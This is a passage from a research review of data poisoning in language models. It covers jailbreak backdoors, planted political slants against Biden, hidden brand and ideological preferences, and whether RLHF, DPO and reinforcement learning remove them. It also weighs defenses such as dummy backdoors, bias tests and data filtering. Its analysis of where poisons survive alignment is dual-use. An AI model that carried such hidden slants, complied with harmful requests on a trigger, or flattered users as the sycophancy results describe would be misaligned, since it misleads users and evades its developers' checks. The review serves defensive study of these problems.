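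*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that does not require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. This might also disable the unknown backdoor, because the researchers found that different jailbreak backdoors changed a model's activations in similar directions. When the triggers were of the same kind, the cosine similarities were 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers.

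The dummy method usually worked against jailbreak backdoors, and it worked better than training directly on refusals. After a poisoned Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on refusals of harmful requests, the backdoors still worked on 24% to 88% of requests, depending on the trigger. The dummy method reduced this to between 1% and 7%. Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO had also nearly eliminated a jailbreak backdoor, so preference pairs may counter this behaviour more effectively than example refusals, though the models and triggers differed.

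Iwahana and colleagues also tested the method on a sentiment task from BackdoorLLM, in which the poisoned model puts "You are stupid" in front of its answer. The attack's success rate fell from between 93.5% and 100% to between 0% and 3%. When the defender started from a finished model, its rating for general helpfulness also fell, from about 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10. Some of the triggers were a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure rather than a fixed word, which suggests that removal can work even when the trigger is diffuse. But the output was always the same insult, so the defender could use the dummy backdoor to teach the model almost exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and then remove it.

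The defender must know what kind of behaviour the dummy backdoor should imitate. When the dummy produced the insult and the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely weakened the jailbreak. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors for different tasks, though this takes more computing and could make the model less useful. It is also unclear which tasks would work against a hidden slant. A dummy bias against one politician might share enough with a hidden bias against another for the method to work, but it might share little with hidden praise for a restaurant chain.

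## Why might alignment leave an opinion or a brand mention in place?

Preference training makes an answer rarer only if the answer earns less reward than the alternatives. If a judge sees nothing wrong with a mildly critical paragraph about Joe Biden, or with a restaurant's name in a list of dinner ideas, the judge's ratings won't make either less common. This condition is narrow, because the mathematics of RLHF implies that even a slight preference for neutral answers would remove most of a slant if training worked perfectly.

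### Equal rewards leave the proportions unchanged

Rafailov and colleagues write the best possible solution to the RLHF objective as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution, with a reward that the preference pairs imply. Comparing a negative answer $y^-$ with a neutral answer $y^0$ to the same question cancels $Z(x)$:

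$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y^0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^0\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^0)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used this ratio to study why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. If two answers earn equal reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as before training. This holds for any value of $\beta$, so a developer can't remove the slant by weakening the penalty.

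GX-Chen and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. Two working programs therefore get the same reward even if one contains a comment recommending a brand. If 5% of a model's working programs contained the comment before training, the ideal solution keeps it in 5% of them.

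Suppose 44.5% of a model's answers on a topic are negative, as they were when Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca against Biden, and the rest are neutral. The odds of a negative answer are then 0.445/0.555, or 0.80. If neutral answers earn 0.2 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, training divides the odds by $\exp(2)$, about 7.4, and 9.8% of answers remain negative. The table also includes a $\beta$ of 0.3. Sanderson and colleagues used these two values for DPO and PPO in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

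| Reward advantage of neutral answers | Negative answers, β = 0.1 (%) | Negative answers, β = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 29.2 |
| 0.1 | 22.8 | 36.5 |
| 0 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| −0.2 | 85.6 | 61.0 |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, since nobody has put that model through preference training.

A reward advantage of 0.2 for the neutral answer is small. In the model of human choice behind RLHF and DPO, a judge prefers one answer to another with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, so an advantage of 0.2 means choosing the neutral answer 55% of the time. A completely indifferent judge would choose it exactly half the time, which is a demanding condition. GPT-4 did not meet it, since it rated the slanted answers about Biden two points lower than clean ones. Human readers might come closer, because they found the bias hard to identify.

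However, a preference that weak is hard to learn from data. Distinguishing a 55% preference from chance takes about 400 comparisons, and few datasets contain that many between slanted and neutral answers about one politician. A reward model would have to learn the preference from other subjects.

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, GPT-4 rated answers that named McDonald's 0.12 points below clean ones and needless refusals 3.71 points below, while ratings normally varied by about three points. If the ratings of two competing answers vary independently by that much, a judge would choose the answer without the brand about 51% of the time, and a real answer over a refusal about 81% of the time. These rough estimates imply that, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal solution would cut brand mentions only from 5% of answers to about 3%, but would divide the odds of a refusal by more than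 a million.

A slant can become more common even when slanted and neutral answers earn the same reward on average. Suppose half of the negative answers earn 0.2 more than the neutral ones and half earn 0.2 less. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponential weights the better half so heavily that the negative share rises from 44.5% to 75.1%. A few unusually good slanted answers could therefore become common even if the typical one is mediocre.

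### What the ideal solution leaves out

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly and for long enough. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 should make the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely relative to the other. Real training stops long before that. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training, so a short run would presumably make only part of the change. The paper also argues that the KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure towards a single outcome, and that developers have to tune it carefully.

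The formula also assumes that training covers every question, but in practice RLHF averages the reward and the penalty over only the prompts in its dataset. If none of those prompts concerns Biden, the objective neither discourages a slant on Biden nor holds the model to its earlier answers about him.

The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each training step changes the weights, shows the same thing:

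$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $w=\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)$ is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Each term raises the probability of a chosen response in the dataset and lowers that of a rejected one. If the dataset has no pairs about Biden, the terms don't directly change the probability of any answer about him. A model that stored its answers to each question separately would then keep its slant unchanged.

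A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so training on other subjects can still change the slant. After a small step of size $\eta$ on one pair, the logarithm of the ratio between a negative and a neutral answer to a Biden question $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,w\,\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y^0\mid x')},\ \nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big\rangle$$

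The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two changes to the weights point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. The effect therefore depends on whether chosen and rejected responses differ in much the same way as negative and neutral answers about Biden. If the rejected responses are often needlessly hostile, training against them might soften the answers about Biden too. If the responses differ only in whether a sum is right, the effect is probably small and could make those answers either more or less negative.

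This spread through shared weights would explain how clean DPO and PPO suppressed a jailbreak backdoor even though the clean pairs never contained its trigger.

### Which data oppose which poison

Developers choose alignment data to correct the faults they expect, and those faults overlap with some poisons much more than with others. The following assessment is inferred from what the data contain, not from test results.

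| Planted behaviour | Data most likely to oppose it | Where it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Harmlessness pairs | Kinds of harm that the pairs don't cover |
| Needless refusals | Helpfulness pairs | Sensitive subjects, where judges accept a refusal |
| A brand in an unrelated answer | Helpfulness pairs | Answers in which the brand sounds natural |
| A slant on a politician | Even-handedness training | Factual answers with a one-sided emphasis |
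| A slant on a company | No standard kind | Most answers about the company |

Harmlessness data could strengthen a refusal poison, since the less harmful of two replies is often the one that declines. Helpfulness data should counteract it, because an excuse doesn't help a user who asks how airplanes fly. The effect of alignment therefore depends partly on the balance between the two kinds of data and on the subject of the refused requests.

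A brand mention is easiest to penalise when it is out of place, such as a McDonald's reference in an explanation of data storage. But when a user asks where to eat, naming a restaurant is part of a good answer. A judge who sees one such answer can't tell whether the model recommends that restaurant too often, because that shows up only across many answers and preference labels compare two at a time.

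Ordinary preference data can also shift a model's opinions in unintended directions. Sanderson and colleagues print a harmlessness pair in which a user asks why many people refuse the COVID-19 vaccine. The chosen reply mentions fears of side effects, and the rejected reply declines to speculate because the vaccines have been "tested and proven safe". The labeller may simply have preferred the reply that answered the question, but a dataset with many such pairs might favour a poison that turns a model against a vaccine maker.

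*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted several traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by replacing both the chosen and the rejected response for about 5% of the prompts in a public preference dataset. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, emerged from standard DPO without any altered data. Training that rewards agreement with the user could preserve a slant when users share it. For example, someone who asks why Biden failed on gun violence may prefer the poisoned model's reply.

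On openly political questions, human judges may favour balance. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, more users trusted the answers. But people asked to think about slant are likely to notice more of it than annotators asked which reply is more helpful.

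### Training and testing for political balance

Developers have commercial reasons to show that their models are balanced. Fortune (2025) reports that a July 2025 US executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written traits. Anthropic has included traits about political balance since early 2024. One is to answer so that a reader could not identify the model as conservative or liberal. This is the most direct published example of training that could reward neutral answers more than slanted ones.

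It covers only some of the topics that Yan and colleagues poisoned. One trait lists abortion rights among the subjects on which the model should not take sides. Biden falls under the general traits about politics. None of the published examples would apply to a slant against OpenAI.

Even on politics, the reward discourages a slant only if the grader recognises it. The poisoned Alpaca's answer on gun violence listed Biden's proposals and then reported that critics found them too weak. A grader might well give this answer full marks, because it offered no opinion in the model's own voice and the traits encourage a model to explain different perspectives. The bias becomes clear only if the model's answers about Biden's opponents are gentler.

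Anthropic's test makes that kind of comparison with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A model answers two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy, and a grading model checks whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Two Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored between 94% and 97%, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

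A slant on one topic would barely affect such a score. With an average of nine pairs per topic, a poison that spoiled 44.5% of the pairs on one topic would lower the overall result by 0.3 percentage points. To detect the slant, a developer would have to check each topic separately, and the attacker's topic would have to be among the 150.

Graders also disagree about what counts as balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a grader like that supplied the reward, training could favour bland, evasive replies over fair ones.

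Anthropic still used this approach in 2026, when *An update on our election safeguards* reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company combines character training with instructions on neutrality in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. Its posts don't report how much each contributes, and they include no test on a model with a planted slant.

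OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test but no specific training method. The test has about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political standpoints, and a grading model scores the answers for five kinds of bias. The Biden slant fits one of these well: "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one viewpoint where several are legitimate. OpenAI reports that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier ones.

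OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, partly because politically slanted questions are rare. A planted slant could go unnoticed in such a figure. If one response in 10,000 concerned Biden and 44.5% of those were slanted, the slanted responses would make up about 0.004% of the total. Because questions about him would be so rare, preference data that reflect everyday use would also contain few of them.

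### How well the explanation fits the experiments

If the rewards in later training determine whether a poisoned behaviour persists, the behaviour should weaken when penalised, remain when neither penalised nor rewarded, and strengthen when rewarded. The main results compare with that expectation as follows.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Reward in the later stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
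| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Against it | From over 90% to almost 0% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Probably a recommendation | Indifferent | From 60% to 51% |
| Hahm and colleagues | The word "AI" | In favour | From 19.4% to nearly 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for a product | Mostly indifferent | Some remained |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a rare string | Against it | Up to 100% remained |
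| Al Mamun and colleagues | Refusals linked to the Democratic Party | No reward (supervised) | From 93% to 26% |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a product | No reward (supervised) | From 19.0 to 2.6 points |

Hahm and colleagues provide the best test of the formula, because their keyword spread only when the biased answers were better than the others. They did not repeat this comparison with an opinion.

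The gibberish is the clearest failure, because it survived both SFT and DPO even though any judge of helpfulness would reject random characters. One possible reason is that DPO directly lowers the probability of only the responses marked as rejected. Harmful compliance is common among the rejected replies in HH-RLHF, but random characters are presumably rare in any preference dataset. If this is the reason, DPO would counter a poison only when the rejected responses show the same fault, and general helpfulness data might not remove advertisements. This is a guess made after the fact, and nobody has tested it.

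The supervised results probably reflect forgetting, which the reward formula does not include. Preference training may cause less forgetting because it usually changes the model less. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate for DPO that was one tenth of their rate for SFT. Less forgetting could help explain why most of the behaviour that Chaudhari and colleagues planted survived DPO on mathematics.

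### Other explanations

Within individual experiments, how often the model saw the poison had little effect on what survived later training. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish attack still persisted when they cut the poison from 0.1% to 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. Graf and colleagues increased the poison a hundredfold, which barely raised the brand preference that remained after SFT. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their sentiment poison varied with its share of the data rather than the number of examples, but they measured how well the model learned the poison, not how long the effect lasted.

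The stage at which the poison enters may matter more. When Sanderson and colleagues ended training with PPO using a poisoned reward model, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted, unlike one planted during SFT and followed by clean DPO. The DPO backdoor may have lasted better because it was more recent or because no clean stage followed it. Recency can't be the whole explanation, since some of the product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' study came from pretraining and outlasted two clean stages.

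Alignment should also remove a backdoor more easily if its trigger is a topic rather than a rare string, since clean data are more likely to touch on the topic than to contain the string. Yet a backdoor with a rare trigger sentence vanished under clean DPO, while product preferences that any relevant question could bring out partly survived it. These cases also differ in the planted behaviour and the later data, so they don't show how much the trigger contributes.

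The evidence on model size is mixed. Sanderson and colleagues' combined SFT and reward-model poison failed only in the smallest model, whereas Graf and colleagues' brand preferences faded more in larger ones. The reward formula doesn't include model size, so it predicts neither result. Size could still matter indirectly, for instance if larger models forget less or generalize more across subjects.

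## Do the results apply to today's largest models?

The results apply in part. In most experiments, larger models learn a planted opinion at least as readily as smaller ones, so scale alone gives little protection. It is much less certain whether later alignment removes the opinion from a very large model, because the experiments that planted opinions in the largest models stopped after the poisoned stage, and those that continued past it used small models and short training.

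### How current training differs

Ettinger and colleagues published the data for every stage of Olmo 3, so it can be compared directly. The table compares its 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons before it answers, with the Alpaca model that Yan and colleagues slanted against Joe Biden.

| | Alpaca | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| SFT examples | 52,002 | 2,253,916 |
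| Preference pairs | None | 200,000 |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | None | 104,869 |

The 520 examples that made up 1% of Alpaca's data would make up 0.02% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. About 72% of the Olmo 3 examples are math, science or code, and less than 4% come from the two collections of ordinary conversations.

Ettinger and colleagues also replaced many of the answers. For ordinary chat, they took only the prompts from public collections and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the responses. This would have removed any slanted answers about Biden planted in those collections, though DeepSeek R1 could have introduced a slant of its own. For much of the mathematics, they kept the reasoning that other groups had published, so the attack in *Thought-Transfer*, which hides recommendations in worked solutions, could still get through.

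The preference stage would do little to correct a slant directly. In each pair, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The pairs therefore contrast strong reasoning with weak reasoning, and no judge compares answers from the model being trained.

A judge does see those answers during reinforcement learning. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, drawn partly from a collection that includes political debates, and a Qwen3 model scores many of the answers for quality. Training then uses the difference between each answer's reward and the average for its group:

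$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers the model wrote to prompt $x$. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If half of the answers are slanted and score 0.7, and the neutral half score 0.8, each slanted answer gets −0.05 and becomes less likely. If all score 0.8, every $A_i$ is zero and the software drops the group. Ettinger and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, so nothing in this stage's objective keeps the model's answers close to its earlier ones.

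Other developers use no such judge. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), post-training of Mellum 2 ends with reinforcement learning in which a program can check every answer. This kind of training does not reward a model for losing a slant, unless the developer adds something like Anthropic's training for political balance.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now takes far more computing than it did two years ago. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that all post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2%, which is about $10,000 at its price of $2 an hour. The larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) has 1.02 trillion parameters. Xiaomi ran a short SFT stage on it and then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, with about 25,000 answers and up to 3.7 billion tokens in each step. By comparison, Sanderson and colleagues' largest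 model had 8 billion parameters, and Chaudhari and colleagues tested DPO on one with 3 billion.

A longer reinforcement learning stage doesn't necessarily weaken a planted opinion, because most of the added training rewards success at tasks such as coding. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which reinforcement learning strengthens the skills a task needs and largely preserves unused ones. If a planted opinion behaves like an unused skill, it could survive extensive training on code. This is only weak evidence, because real networks share weights between subjects much more than the simplified model does.

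Developers also repeat stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes DeepSeek R1's recipe as SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT and reinforcement learning again. The second SFT stage trains on the best outputs of the model from the previous stage, which could carry a poison forward. If the developer selects outputs for correct answers, and a correct answer also recommends a brand, the recommendation enters the new SFT data without any further action by the attacker. The experiments on clean later stages don't test this because their later data didn't come from the poisoned model.

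### Larger models and a slant against Biden

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested how susceptibility to poisoning changes with model size. They had Claude 3 answer 150 questions about Biden as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 questions for testing and mixed up to 100 answers to the others into passages from books, so that at most 2% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. They were simulating a company that accidentally collects one-sided news articles, but the effect on a model would be the same if an attacker had supplied them.

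They fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two each of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and Yi 1.5. A grading model scored political bias from 0 to 1 after each of five passes over the data. Bowen and colleagues then estimated how the increase in bias depended on size within a series:

$$\text{increase in bias} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

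where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha_s$ is a separate starting level for each series. They also adjusted for the poisoning rate. After five passes $\beta$ was 0.040. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large gained about 0.09 more bias.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn such behaviour faster. For political bias, this relationship became statistically significant only after the fourth training pass. After the first pass, $\beta$ was 0.021, which could easily be chance (p = 0.40).

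Gemma-2 weakened the overall trend because its larger versions learned less bias. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 99.7% or more after every pass, but they don't know the cause. The 2-billion-parameter version was unusually easy to bias, which may explain the reversal without the larger versions being especially robust. The general trend is significant after every pass when Gemma-2 is excluded, but excluding it after seeing the results makes that test less convincing.

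OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned the slant, coming close to the maximum bias score after five passes over the training data. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

These results measure how readily a model learns a poison, not how long it keeps it, because Bowen and colleagues did no clean training afterwards. Citing *Sleeper Agents*, they warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. There is little evidence that poisoned opinions are harder to remove from larger models. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues implanted faded more in larger models, although Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor lasted better in them.

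### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, so attacks need not become harder as datasets grow. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and poisoned the data so that a rare string would make the models write gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

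The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a rare trigger, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their results fit the formula

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples it gives 61% for the smallest dataset and 49% for the largest, so a hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker 12 percentage points. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit as well.

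Draganov and colleagues found the opposite when the poison was a hidden liking for Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

The two findings are compatible if clean examples weaken a poison only when they fit its trigger. The poison's effect would then depend on the poisoned share of the examples that fit the trigger, which is the $s$ in the blending formula for virtual prompt injection. The next table shows this share for 520 poisoned examples, first in a dataset like Alpaca's and then in one as large as Olmo 3's. The calculation assumes that clean data mention Biden as often as Alpaca's do, in seven of 52,002 examples.

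| Trigger | Poisoned share, Alpaca's size (%) | Poisoned share, Olmo 3's size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 100 | 100 |
| Questions about Biden | 99 | 63 |
| None | 1 | 0.02 |

Extra clean data wouldn't weaken a poison triggered by the rare string, because clean text never contains that string. A poison with no trigger, like AutoPoison's, would almost disappear. The Biden slant falls between them. By the blending formula, the share of negative answers would drop from 44.5% to about 28%, a much smaller drop than a 43-fold increase in data might suggest. This estimate is rough, and real conversations may mention Biden much more often than Alpaca's do. The failure with 100 documents also shows that the model must see a poison enough times to learn it, even when the poison's share is high.

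Dilution therefore gives a large developer some protection against a slant on a popular subject, because the data contain plenty of ordinary writing about it. It gives much less protection when the subject is an obscure company or a new product.

### When the clean data come afterwards

Souly and colleagues also tested the effect of clean training after poisoning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, then on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the jailbreak backdoor hardly ever worked, even though the instructions were not designed to counter it.

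This is a better result for the developer than Al Mamun and colleagues' test, in which some planted refusals survived 150 passes over 1,000 instructions about cricket. Both models were trained on similar total amounts of clean data. Varied instructions may cause more forgetting than repeating the same thousand, although the planted behaviours and training settings also differed. Developers shuffle their SFT data, so poisoned examples keep appearing until the stage ends, and any forgetting would have to happen in later stages.

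Clean pretraining weakened backdoors more slowly. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued its pretraining on clean text. In one run the trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each drop took longer than the one before. Three backdoors that had worked almost every time faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training batches.

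Examples that opposed the behaviour removed it much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment with German questions answered in English, which taught the model not to use German even when a user did. About 2,000 of these examples brought the attack's success rate on Pythia close to zero, and 100 brought it below 30% on GPT-3.5. This again depends on knowing which behaviour to oppose, and they say they did not assess realistic post-training.

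### A hidden preference in GPT-4.1

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a much larger model that OpenAI had already aligned, on data meant to make it favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table shows how often it named the target after three treatments of the poisoned data. The first removed a random tenth of the examples, as a comparison. In the second, a model given the target and the method of attack removed the examples it flagged as suspicious. In the third, a model reworded every answer.

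| Target | Random removal (%) | Informed filter (%) | Rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

Models trained on clean data almost never gave these answers. With 50 questions per figure, differences of ten points may be due to chance, but rewording lowered all four rates and nearly removed the preference for Stalin. The other preferences remained strong.

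The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage because every example in the dataset was poisoned. This poison's effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, so someone who contributes 1% of a dataset would achieve much less. A question about favourites is also an easier test for the attack to pass than the one Yan and colleagues used, because a model that names Reagan as its favourite president might still describe his policies fairly.

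Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged 100% of evaluations of models with the standard attack and 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned control. The control was Gemma-3, a Google model, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test would work on GPT-4.1. Given the false alarms, a developer would need further evidence before discarding a model. Direct questioning did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

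Draganov and colleagues did not test any later alignment stage or reinforcement learning. Their poison came after alignment, as in Yan and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5, but a model poisoned in a developer's own pipeline would still go through the long later stages of training.

### Tracing a slant in a deployed model

A slanted answer from a public chatbot isn't enough to show that someone poisoned its training data. The operator may have written the slant into the system prompt, or the chatbot may have repeated a biased web page it found in a search. A recommendation may be an advertisement that the operator discloses. None of these changes the model's weights, so an investigator can check for them by running the same model without the system prompt, web search or advertising.

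Even if the slant remains, it may not come from an attack. In Bowen and colleagues' scenario, it comes from a company's careless selection of news. Ettinger and colleagues removed SFT examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", which had presumably come from the models that wrote the examples. To establish poisoning, an investigator would have to find the suspicious examples, retrain the model without them and see whether the slant disappears. Outsiders could attempt this with Olmo 3, whose data are public, but with a closed model they would need the developer's help.
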